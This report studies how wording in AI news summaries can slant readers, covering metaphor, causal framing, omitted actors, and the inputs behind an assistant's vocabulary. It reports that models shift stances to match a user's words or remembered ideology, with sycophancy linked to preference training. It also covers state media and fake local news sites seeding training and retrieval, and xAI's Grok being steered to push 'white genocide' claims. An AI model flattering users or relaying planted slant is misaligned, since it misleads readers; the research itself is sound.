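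Researchers disagree about whether a metaphor can persuade people who don't notice it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think it can, because people who forgot the metaphor seemed to respond to it as much as those who remembered it. But someone can notice a word while reading and forget it a few minutes later. Steen and colleagues also cite research in which metaphors were more persuasive when people recognized them as metaphors.

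Experiments on immigration give some reason to worry about familiar metaphors. *When People are Floods* (Mendelsohn and Budak, 2025) reviews studies in which water metaphors increased support for a border wall and animal metaphors increased support for restricting immigration. More extreme language sometimes had the opposite effect. In one study, metaphors that presented refugees as criminals moved right-wing populist voters away from anti-immigration positions. An AI summary is much more likely to contain "wave" than "vermin", and readers have less reason to object to "wave".

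*The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, reports that the metaphors scholars pick out in critical analyses of political texts are typically more negative and more extreme than those tested in experiments. Experiments may therefore be a better guide to summaries than to political speeches.

A summarizer can't avoid metaphor entirely. Even "thefts rose" describes a number as if it had a height. But height doesn't suggest hiring police or reopening a youth programme, so neither side in the town has reason to object. A sensible check is whether a metaphor implies a remedy, a threat or a culprit that one side would dispute. "A flood of migrants" fails this check, while "arrivals rose from 20,000 to 30,000" passes and is more informative. If the metaphor is part of the story, because a minister used it and others objected, the summary should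 quote it and name the minister.

### Detecting metaphors automatically

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models for the task. Mendelsohn and Budak measured seven metaphors for immigrants in 400,000 American tweets from 2018 and 2019. The metaphors were animals, vermin, parasites, physical pressure, water, commodities and war. For each one, they gave a tweet two scores and added them together:

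- **Words.** A language model listed the metaphorical expressions and matched each to one of the seven. The researchers divided the number of matches by the natural logarithm of the tweet's length in words plus one. One water metaphor in a six-word tweet therefore scores 1/ln 7, or about 0.51.
- **Overall meaning.** A second model measured how close the whole tweet was in meaning to sample sentences such as "they flood in". This can pick up a metaphor that no single word expresses. Using whole sentences instead of the word "water" also kept the method from giving too much weight to tweets about migrants who were literally crossing the sea.

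The researchers checked the scores against the judgements of paid online raters, with about eight raters for each of 1,600 tweets. They counted a tweet as metaphorical if at least 30% of its raters did. The method used for the main analysis scored a metaphorical tweet higher than a non-metaphorical one about 73% of the time, which is well above chance but too unreliable for judging a single summary. Part of the difficulty is that the raters also disagreed with each other. Their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

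Conservative authors scored higher on all seven metaphors, most clearly on war and water. Among liberals, those further to the left used more animal, vermin and parasite metaphors than moderates did. Mendelsohn and Budak read some of the highest-scoring liberal tweets and found that many quoted opponents to criticize them, or protested that the government was caging people "like animals". The scores don't separate these uses from sincere ones. This would be a serious problem when scoring news summaries, which often report the words politicians use.

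Fuoli and colleagues set a more general task, asking ten models to mark every metaphor in the film reviews. They scored the models using F1, which combines the share of marked words that were correct with the share of metaphorical words that the model found. The best model, which they had trained on reviews marked by people, reached a median of 0.79 out of 1. Another reached 0.73 with instructions alone. Models newer than these, which date from 2025, may do better, but part of the gap between these scores and a perfect one comes from uncertainty about what counts as a metaphor.

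Nobody seems to have published a measurement of metaphor in AI summaries. The closest evidence concerns how models respond to metaphors in a prompt. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes an illustrative example in which describing crime as a virus moves a model's advice towards education and social programmes. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but it raises the possibility that a metaphor in an article could affect what a model writes about remedies, even if its summary omits the metaphor.

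Researchers applying Mendelsohn and Budak's method to summaries would need to account for length. If an 800-word article uses "flood" once and a model keeps the word in a 30-word summary, the word score rises from 0.15 to 0.29, although the model has added no metaphors. The increase is meaningful because one metaphor is more prominent in a short text, but researchers would also need to count the metaphors the model introduced.

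## Which causes and which actors a summary puts first

A summary with no loaded label and no metaphor can still suggest who is responsible for a problem. Suppose the local article on the town's thefts contains three more facts. The council closed the youth programme to save money, the police link many of the thefts to a few repeat offenders, and a 17-year-old who used to attend the programme has admitted stealing a bicycle. Anyone summarizing the article now has four choices to make:

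| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Which cause to name | "Police link many of the thefts to a few repeat offenders." | "Thefts have risen since the town lost its youth programme." |
| One case or general conditions | "A 17-year-old has admitted stealing a bicycle." | "Reported thefts rose from 500 to 560 in a year." |
| Whether to name who acted | "The council closed the youth programme." | "The youth programme closed." |
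| Which event to put first | "The council closed the youth programme. The next year, reported thefts rose." | "Reported thefts rose last year. The council had closed the youth programme the year before." |

The article supports every one of these sentences, and a writer can use any of them without openly blaming anybody.

### One true cause among several

Most events have many causes, and people name only a few of them. A house fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped match, but investigators don't list oxygen because it is always there. People tend to name whatever departed from what is normal, or whatever somebody could have prevented. This works well for house fires, where everyone agrees on what is normal. But in the town, a resident who thinks any decent council provides a youth programme will see its closing as the cause of the thefts. Another, who expects teenagers to obey the law with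 or without a youth club, will see the thieves as the cause. The two could agree on every fact in the article, and even that keeping the programme open would have prevented some thefts.

In the United States, Republicans more often explain poverty by the behaviour of poor people, and Democrats by an unequal society. Researchers who study political slant in AI models therefore treat the choice of cause as a sign of political leaning. For example, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) includes an emphasis on structural explanations for inequality in its description of one political outlook, along with support for regulation and worker protections.

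A summarizer also has to decide how far back to follow a chain of causes. *Causal Humility* (2026), a paper on fairness and causal models, gives the example of a dataset that records people's education but not their unequal access to it. Education then looks like a fact about the individual, because the data leave out the institutions that produced the differences. Similarly, a summary that explains the bicycle theft by the boy's empty evenings stops one step before the council's decision. Going further back isn't necessarily more neutral. The council may have closed the programme because the national government cut its grant, and each extra step moves responsibility to someone else, usually on weaker evidence.

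It is easier to check whether a writer traces the chain of causes equally far back for both sides. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists, among the ways to slant a text, explaining an ally's failures by circumstances and an opponent's by personal flaws. If a summary blames a recession for one mayor's deficit and extravagance for another's, the article should contain evidence that the two cases differ. How much space each cause deserves is a separate question of due weight.

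### One person's story or general conditions

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic news, which presents an issue through a particular person or event, from thematic news, which covers trends and background. He found that most television coverage of public issues was episodic. The FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares episodic stories to a telephoto lens and thematic stories to a wide-angle lens.

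Iyengar (1987), in *Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs*, tested whether the way television news presents a problem affects whom viewers hold responsible for it. Participants watched seven news stories, one of which varied between groups, and then explained national problems such as poverty in their own words. Viewers tended to hold society responsible after a story about poverty as a general condition, while those who saw a story about a particular poor person tended to hold the individual responsible. These explanations independently affected how viewers rated the president. Iyengar found something similar in the 1986 General Social Survey, where how much public assistance people thought a poor family should get depended on how the question described the family. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, concluded that television's reliance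 on episodic coverage, meaning stories about particular cases or events, obscures the connection between problems like poverty and what political leaders do about them.

The evidence is weaker than the reputation of these experiments suggests. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, write that the results went in the expected direction but were not statistically significant, although Iyengar had described the influence of framing as significant. They also cite Dhavan Shah and colleagues, who argued that Iyengar had confused whether a story is about a single event or a lasting problem with whether it is about individuals or society. For example, a report on the council's vote to close the youth programme would be about a single event but would direct attention to a public decision.

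Springer and Harwood ran an experiment with 197 American students. Some read an article that used statistics to argue for abolishing Social Security, the government pension programme. Others read the same arguments through the story of a retiree who wanted to abolish it, and they were more likely to agree. The story's effect on ideas of responsibility depended on the retiree. Readers were more likely to think that people should provide for their own old age when he was a 73-year-old chief executive who had chosen to retire, but not when he was a 65-year-old with a high school education whose memory problems had forced him to retire. The researchers had meant the executive to seem less typical of older people, but readers rated the two men as equally typical. A simpler explanation for the difference may be that a wealthy executive is a better example of someone who doesn't need a state pension.

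Focusing on one person does not necessarily increase the blame placed on that person. Simmons (2019) compared an account of a police shooting that stressed the officer's excellent record with one that stressed racial differences between the police department and the community. He expected the account stressing the officer's record to reduce blame. The results on framing were inconclusive, but respondents' race and ideology made a clear difference.

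It is therefore hard to predict how readers would react to a summary that opened with the 17-year-old. Some would blame him, and others would feel sorry for him. Keeping his story but dropping the figures would cause a more predictable problem, because readers can't tell from one stolen bicycle whether theft is rising or how typical he is.

### Leaving out who acted

English has several ways to describe an action without naming the person who did it. *To Protect and To Serve?* (2021), a study of news about police violence, distinguishes passives that name the actor ("He was killed by police") from agentless passives ("He was killed"). A writer can also use an intransitive verb, which takes no object, as in "a man died". Nominalization turns the action into a noun, as in "an officer-involved shooting". Summary B uses an intransitive verb in "since its youth programme closed". Its readers learn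 about a possible cause of the thefts, but not that the council now voting on police officers closed the programme.

Sentences often leave out the actor for ordinary reasons. Reporters may not yet know who fired a shot, or the actor may be obvious, as in "the suspect was arrested". In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) examined whether news about the police leaves out the actor more often than these reasons would explain. From transcripts of American television news from 2013 to 2019, they collected about 467,000 sentences describing 5,759 police killings and 7,943 gun homicides by civilians. For the civilian killings, they used only stories that named a suspect, so that reporters could have named an actor in both kinds of story.

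Software identified who did what to whom in each sentence. The researchers called a sentence obfuscatory if it contained a passive, a nominalization, an intransitive verb or no agent. In the raw data this applied to 36% of sentences about police killings and 29% of those about civilian killings. The table shows the gap after they adjusted for the victim's age, sex and race, the television station and the local market:

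| | Share for civilian killings | Extra for police killings |
|---|---|---|
| Any obfuscatory structure, all sentences | 29.4% | 7.4 points |
| No explicit agent, all sentences | 24.8% | 3.4 points |
| Any obfuscatory structure, first sentence | 28.2% | 12.0 points |
| No explicit agent, first sentence | 20.7% | 7.1 points |

The rows for "any obfuscatory structure" include sentences such as "A man was killed by a police officer", which does name the killer, so the rows for "no explicit agent" measure missing actors better. The gap is smaller in those rows, but it is still considerable in first sentences, where police killings lack an explicit agent about a third more often.

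The overall gap was about twice as large when the victim had no reported weapon. The researchers found no evidence that conservative station owners or local voting patterns explained the gap. In a sample of six police departments, however, the wording of official statements about shootings correlated with that of later news reports, which suggests that reporters were repeating it. *Quantifying Media Representation Dynamics Across 25 Years of News Reporting* (2026) also finds that news on policing-related deaths represents officials' points of view much more than those of civilians. A model that summarized such coverage faithfully would reproduce both the wording and the imbalance.

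To see how the wording affects readers, Moreno-Medina and colleagues gave 2,402 American adults a short news story about a real police killing, with the names removed. Chance decided which of four versions each person read, and whether the story mentioned that the man "was reportedly armed". Afterwards the participants retold the story, and research assistants coded half of the retellings:

| How the story opened | Retellings stating that police shot or killed the man | Retellings in the active voice |
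|---|---|---|
| "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" | 92% | 73% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer" | 91% | 59% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | 90% | 46% |
| "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting" | 76% | 38% |

Compared with the active version, the two "officer-involved shooting" versions together reduced the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, as large an effect as mentioning that the man was reportedly armed. Support for departmental penalties fell by 7%, and for legal penalties by 8%. The effect on wider attitudes was smaller. When participants divided an imaginary $100 between a group for police reform and one for officers' well-being, the reform group got about $2.50 less.

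Using the passive voice while still naming the officer made no significant difference to any of the judgements about the officer. In this experiment, whether the sentence included the person who acted mattered much more than whether it was passive, though writing teachers often warn that the passive voice hides responsibility.

### The order of events

Readers often take the order in which a summary presents events as a hint about causes. "The council closed the youth programme. The next year, reported thefts rose" makes the closing sound like the start of the trouble, while mentioning the thefts first makes the closing sound more like background. Both versions give the same events and dates, so a fact-checker would have no reason to prefer either.

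Where a summary begins can matter more than the order of what follows. If police blocked a march, protesters threw stones, and police then used tear gas, a summary that begins with the stones makes the tear gas look like a reaction to violence. Starting with the blocked march makes the stone-throwing look like a reaction too. AI summaries in web browsers sometimes reorder events and drop hedges.

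Order also matters within a sentence. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* lists the use of "but" or "however" to undercut a point the writer has just made. "Ten officers might deter thieves, but residents want the youth programme back" ends with the case for the programme, and swapping the two clauses would end it with the case for hiring the officers. The paper assigns a direction of bias to each device in its list, which classifies texts but doesn't measure how far readers move.

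### Wording or missing information?

Equivalence framing changes only the wording, as in "A police officer killed a man" and "A man was killed by a police officer". "A man was killed" also leaves out who killed him. Of the town's four pairs, only the pair that reorders events is equivalent, since both versions include the same actor and dates. The other three differ in content. For example, someone who reads only that the programme closed does not know who closed it.

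In the police experiment, only the active version and the passive version that names the officer clearly carry the same information, and their effects did not differ significantly. With about 600 readers per version, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of less than about 7 points, so a small effect of grammar alone remains possible. The 9-point effect came from versions that are less explicit about who killed the man. Moreno-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that their versions do not all carry the same information.

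Missing information may not explain the whole effect. Among readers of "killed in an officer-involved shooting", 90% still reported that police had shot or killed the man, though readers of "died in an officer-involved shooting" missed this more often. The researchers conclude that readers of the "killed" version understood what had happened but responded to it differently from readers of the active sentence, perhaps because the active sentence gave a more vivid picture.

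This conclusion is uncertain, partly because a reader can correctly guess that an officer fired and still be less sure of it than someone who read it directly. The phrase "officer-involved shooting" may also suggest an exchange of fire or make the story sound official, so its effect could differ from the effect of leaving the officer out. The researchers couldn't test "A man was killed" by itself, because readers would not have known that police were involved. A cleaner experiment would vary only the opening and end every version with the fact that the officer fired the fatal shot.

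The same caution applies to Iyengar's experiments. A report on national poverty and a report on one poor family contain different facts, and viewers may be responding sensibly to those. Citing such an experiment as proof that "word choice" changes minds makes readers seem more gullible than the evidence shows, and it suggests the wrong fix. Changing "was killed by police" to "police killed" in thousands of summaries would probably achieve little, while restoring a missing actor or cause gives readers information they can use.

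### How AI models assign responsibility

Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had three small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic summarize about 2,000 news articles and also retell them as stories from the viewpoint of an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a witness or a neutral observer. The two models that hadn't written a given text then judged whether it left out who committed a harmful act (for instance, by changing "the army burned the village" to "the village burned"), swapped the roles of perpetrator and victim, or presented a cause and its effect as just one event after another.

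Both judges agreed on an unjustified change of this kind in 0.4% of the summaries and 6.4% of the stories. The rate for summaries is low, but the ones in the study averaged 304 words and were set to keep a little over half of the article's length. A thirty-word summary has to leave out far more, so its writer may well drop an actor or a cause.

Counting passives can miss such changes. Passives made up 13.5% of the verbs in the original articles and 6.5% in the stories, so by that measure the stories were clearer about who acted. In one case, the source reported that a man had allegedly raped his former partner. The retelling described a conversation that "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", which is in the active voice but does not mention an attacker. Checking for contradictions would not have caught this change either. Of 1,445 stories about events such as crimes, attacks and disasters,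 562 contained nothing that contradicted the article, yet at least one judge found a change in responsibility in 34% of those. The judges agreed on only 27 of the 562, so the true rate is uncertain.

Of the changes that affected a perpetrator and had a clear direction, about two-thirds made the perpetrator seem less responsible. The "neutral observer" was the most lenient narrator, with 35 changes that reduced the perpetrator's responsibility and 2 that increased it. These numbers are small and come from stories, but they suggest that asking a model for a detached voice might make it vaguer about who did what. People also disagree about when such vagueness is acceptable. Three of the researchers relabelled 18 cases in which the judges had disputed whether a change was justified, and they agreed with each other no more often than chance.

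The evidence is less clear on whether models favor individual or structural explanations. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) asked three models to explain why people of different genders, races, religions and nationalities had succeeded or failed in situations such as school, work and sport. The models tended to attribute success to effort or ability and failure to luck or task difficulty. But the larger models favored causes within the person more than the smallest one did. If the first pattern carried over to poverty, models would tend to blame circumstances, while the second would make larger models more likely to blame the poor. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) also finds biases in how three open models use personal and situational causes to interpret social media posts.

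Explaining one person's exam result differs from explaining a national poverty rate, so neither study shows which causes a model would keep in a summary about poverty or crime. A direct test would give models articles that devote equal space to an individual cause and a structural one, ask for thirty-word summaries, and record which cause remains.

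## Where an assistant's wording comes from

Suppose the local article on the thefts refers to "thieves", and an assistant's summary calls them "criminals". The word could have come from any of six inputs:

| Input | How "criminals" could get into the summary |
|---|---|
| Training text | Most of the crime news the model learned from used the word. |
| Later training on preferences | The people or models that rated its practice answers liked blunt wording. |
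| The operator's hidden instructions | The company that runs the assistant told it to use the word. |
| Retrieved documents | The assistant searched the web and found a campaign group's page that used the word. |
| The user's own words | The user asked, "What is the council doing about these criminals?" |
| Memory | The user had complained about criminals in earlier conversations. |

Someone who sees only the summary can't tell which of these inputs led to its wording. Researchers can find out by changing one input and keeping the others the same. That is easy with a user's question and nearly impossible with the training text of a commercial model, so the evidence is better for some inputs than for others.

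### Training text

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. Phrases that are common there become likely in the model's answers, so anyone who publishes a lot of free text has some influence on those answers. The best evidence of this influence concerns governments. In the six studies of *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese state media from the web into models' answers.

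The researchers first searched a public collection of training text for long sequences of words that also appeared in newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government or in an official news app. About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64% of the Chinese-language text and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would have kept most of the copied text.

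To test the effect of such text, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an older open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. The training also changed the labels the model used. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied it and described a system that "fully reflects people's democracy".

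This experiment shows that training text can have such an effect in a small model. Whether it has done so in commercial models can only be inferred, because outsiders can't retrain those models without the state media. Several findings suggest that it has. Given the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, commercial models completed 3 to 10% of them. Research assistants who compared GPT-3.5's answers in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in the local language if the country's press was less free. Each finding has other possible explanations, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, people who write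 in Chinese may be friendlier to China even where no official has influenced them.

The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, but co-author Messing has repeated the main tests on current ones. On questions about Chinese leaders and institutions, every model still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English. In spot checks, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro also used the official phrase "whole-process people's democracy" in English.

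State media make up only 0.2 to 0.6% of the English web pages examined by Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. The share of those state media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent jump happened because independent broadcasters began to block the programs that collect web text. Some of it depends on classification, since the researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count the American agency behind Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%. State media make up a larger share of web pages in languages with little other text online, such as Uyghur, where they supply 17.8%.

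These outlets disagree about labels as well as facts. In English, Russian state media wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia "annexed" it. The English articles that Li and colleagues compared included about fifty times as many from Russian state media as from Ukrainian state media. This doesn't show that a model would write "rejoined", because the researchers didn't count articles from private news outlets, which also write about Crimea.

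### The language of the question

If models learn vocabulary from the text in each language, a summary should change with the language of the request. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics, such as immigration and climate change, in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten in response to a neutral request. Software then placed the neutral passages on a line between the model's case for and its case against. The researchers call the average position of the neutral passages the neutral point. If a model's neutral passages resemble its case for climate policy more in Greek than in English, the neutral point has moved.

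Language accounted for 62% of the variation that the researchers could trace to language, topic or model, while the choice of model accounted for only 12%. A user would therefore see less change, on average, from switching assistants than from switching languages. But no language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer couldn't correct the lean with one adjustment per language.

All of this concerns only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% was between passages that the same model wrote in the same language, on the same topic and for the same side. The researchers attribute this 88% to the wording of the prompts, since it remained when they removed the randomness from the models' output. "Wording" is too broad a description, because the prompts also asked for different genres and different aspects of a topic. Two "neutral" passages on climate change might differ because they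 had different subjects. The 88% therefore does not measure the effect of a user swapping one label for another.

The study shows that the language of a request matters, but not why. The researchers translated each prompt only once, so they could not separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translation's wording. They also looked for a link to national cultural values and found none beyond chance. Training text is still a plausible explanation, but the study didn't test it.

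### Training on preferences

After a model has learned from web text, its developer usually trains it further on judgements about its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers also use language models as raters. Without anyone writing a rule about immigration, the model could learn to say "undocumented" rather than "illegal" because raters consider it more polite. It could also learn to repeat the user's own terms if raters find those answers more helpful.

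Training on human feedback and training to follow instructions could plausibly affect an assistant's wording, but the available evidence concerns opinions. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that training on human feedback can strengthen sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Amayuelas and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left. Neither finding shows that such training changes which labels a model uses in a summary. A good test would compare the same model's summaries before and after each stage of training, but companies rarely release the versions needed.

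Without such a test, it is hard to tell what a model absorbed from the web and what its developer taught it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, ran into this problem when it asked ten commercial models to write political criticism, such as pamphlets and limericks. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the models were much more willing to criticize authorities in countries such as Chile and Japan than in countries that punish such criticism, including China and Saudi Arabia. The board could not determine the cause, but it suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data or that companies might have weighed their own legal risks.

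### The operator's hidden instructions

The company that offers an assistant to the public, called the operator, can place instructions before every conversation. Developers call these instructions the system prompt, and users normally don't see them. The system prompt is the most direct input for controlling vocabulary because it can name the words to use.

In 2024 OpenAI told The Free Press, an American news site, that it had instructed ChatGPT not to express preferences or offer opinions about political candidates or issues, even when users asked for them. That rule covers stance, so an assistant could follow it and still write that criminals are "preying on" a town. Some developers now also give their assistants instructions about using neutral terms.

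Models respond to instructions, as they did in the Swedish audit by Bruinsma and colleagues. Slant that a user or operator asks for is called prompting bias, while slant that appears unasked is called latent bias. An experiment at Yale tested both on readers. With an ordinary product, though, outsiders usually have to guess the instructions from the answers. An unusual label could come from the system prompt, or just as easily from any of the other five inputs.

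### Documents the assistant retrieves

Many assistants search the web before they answer, and the text they find goes into the prompt alongside the user's question. A summary of that text can easily repeat its labels. In September 2026, *Politico Magazine* published an audit of seven chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard asked the chatbots about candidates and issues in the American midterm elections that had been covered by 12 "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that look like independent local newspapers. It chose six sites from the left and six from the right.

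The chatbots cited a partisan site of this kind in 48.2% of their 168 answers, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). In 7.7% of the answers, the text cited no other kind of source. Only one answer mentioned that the site was partisan. ChatGPT cited such sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%, but each chatbot answered only 24 questions. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. NewsGuard's analysts thought this might have more to do with how often the left-leaning sites publish than with any bias in the chatbots.

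NewsGuard deliberately asked about subjects that the sites had covered, so the 48.2% is not a rate for election questions in general. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells labels for news sources. Its figures count citations and don't show how often a partisan site's wording ended up in an answer, though the analysts wrote that voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries".

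Li and colleagues come closer to showing an effect on the answers. They asked four models which country a disputed territory belongs to and gave them articles from state media. When the articles came only from one claimant's outlets, the answers shifted towards that country's claim. The shift was largest with articles in English, which governments often write for foreign readers. When the articles came from all the claimants' state media, the answers became more consistent across languages. The models, which included GPT-4o, were already old when the study came out, so the size of the shift may be different now.

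State media also made the answers less factual in 8 of 16 tests and more factual in 2. But the researchers measured factuality as agreement with Wikipedia, which is a questionable source on who owns a disputed territory.

### The user's own words

A user's question often contains a label that the assistant can repeat. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues studied whether such labels also affect the position a model takes. Their dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, including abortion, climate policy and the war in Ukraine. They tested seven open-weight models and three closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters.

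The researchers wrote pairs of questions about the same policy in the vocabulary of opposite sides. In one pair, the first question was whether Britain should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The second replaced those phrases with "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". The models answered each question five times in two formats. In one, they rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale. In the other, they wrote up to 50 words, which three LLM judges placed on the same scale. Human raters checked 200 of these texts and came within a point of the judges' score 95% of the time.

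On average, the two vocabularies produced answers 0.74 points apart, with each answer closer to the side whose words the question used. Since the scale runs from 1 to 5, this is a little under a fifth of its length. In some pairs, the change of words was enough to move a model from one side of the issue to the other:

| | Seven open-weight models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a reversal, agreement scale | 24.0% | 7.3% |
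| Pairs with a reversal, written answers | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Average of the two formats | 16.9% | 4.2% |

The closed models differed greatly from one another. On the agreement scale, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. The figure for written answers from open-weight models is uncertain because it ranges from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge.

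As with labels in experiments on people, many of these pairs differ in meaning. Calling the war "unprovoked" is a claim about who is to blame, and calling a government a "regime" suggests that it is illegitimate. A model that answers the two questions differently may be responding to those claims, and the researchers accept that their pairs are not strictly equivalent. Vocabulary had its largest effect on questions about Gaza (1.10 points) and its smallest on questions about immigration (0.28). The immigration result resembles that of Merolla and colleagues, who found that labels for immigrants made no detectable difference to Americans' policy views.

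Models' answers shifted more when a question assumed a disputed claim, as in "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" Across both formats, questions that assumed opposing claims produced answers 1.14 points apart. Part of this gap may come from answers agreeing with the claim itself rather than from a change in their position on the policy.

POLI-SHIFT measures the stances of models, not readers, so the 0.74-point figure does not show how far anyone's opinion would move. The researchers also did not count which labels the models used in their answers or ask them to summarize an article. The written answers are the closest thing to summaries in the study, and in those the closed models moved by only 0.25 to 0.36 points. An assistant summarizing an article also has the article's wording to follow. A user who asks about "the Kiev regime" will probably sometimes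 get a summary containing that phrase, but the study did not measure how often.

The study also does not establish the cause. Models may have learned from web text that certain words go with certain opinions, or preference training may have taught them to agree with users. Across their tests, the researchers found no consistent ranking of models that would point to one training method.

### What the assistant remembers

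In the same study, the models also read a short biography of the user before answering a survey question. Changing "liberal" to "conservative" in the biography moved the answers of six open-weight models by 0.83 to 1.48 points, and those of two closed models by 0.61 and 0.68. The user's race, sex, age and education made little difference.

An assistant with memory may be able to infer a user's ideology, which few users state outright. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, reports a test of this on real accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent questions from their accounts about candidates, the government's record, voting choices and local election news. The extension asked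 each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two LLM judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers were personalized.

ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers measured how much more two answers differed in slant when one was written with memory than when both were written without it. The extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect.

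The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting choices, so an audit for endorsements alone would have missed the shift. CITP thinks the slant comes from what the answers emphasized, but it inferred this by elimination, after finding no substantial differences in their sources or tone. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes an earlier version of the results, in which answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. CITP's analysis is still preliminary, and it doesn't report whether memory changed the labels in the answers.

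Personalization could have a larger effect than these figures show. Even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's full name and approximate location, so the comparison answers may also have been slightly personalized. But for an ordinary election question, the Princeton figures are a better guide than the much larger shifts in POLI-SHIFT, which come from an artificial situation where the user states an ideology and the model has to pick a number.

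### Deliberate influence

A company or government can also use these inputs to set vocabulary on purpose. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. As Waight and colleagues note, xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a specific political topic. The company described the change as unauthorized. Users noticed quickly because the replies were obviously off topic. They would have found it much harder to notice a change only in which of two ordinary labels Grok used when the subject came up.

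Governments can use the law to influence an assistant's wording. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that China's regulations require AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content. The rules are public, but a user reading a summary from a Chinese model can't tell which omissions or phrases result from them.

Anyone can also publish text for assistants to find. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an investigation for the American broadcaster NPR, describes ten websites that each promoted one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. They belonged to a network of 37 sites whose operators NPR could not identify. One, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in his district cared about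 affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first, credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan" and cited the Beacon. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of NPR's test answers, about half of them. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so developers can do something about this.

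It is less clear whether governments publish text in order to influence models. ABC News reports that the researchers who studied Chinese state media found no evidence that they do. State media already had human audiences to persuade, and their influence on models may be a side effect. Now that researchers have documented this influence, though, governments have a reason to pursue it.

Some developers have begun to filter their training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), about a model designed to treat European languages more equally, describes special filters for Russian. One reason is Portal Kombat, a network of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda, which a French government agency exposed in 2024. Another is that Russian law punishes people for expressing certain views, such as some on gay rights, so Russian text on those subjects mostly contains the official position. Filtering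 is a sensible precaution, but someone still has to decide which Russian wordings count as propaganda, and that decision also shapes the model's vocabulary.

This kind of influence is harder to notice than a false claim because a slanted label is often defensible in any single summary. The slant becomes visible only when someone compares many summaries and finds, for example, that the model calls one side's fighters "militants" and the other's "terrorists" after similar attacks. Users can't easily make that comparison because each of them sees only a few answers and may misremember them.

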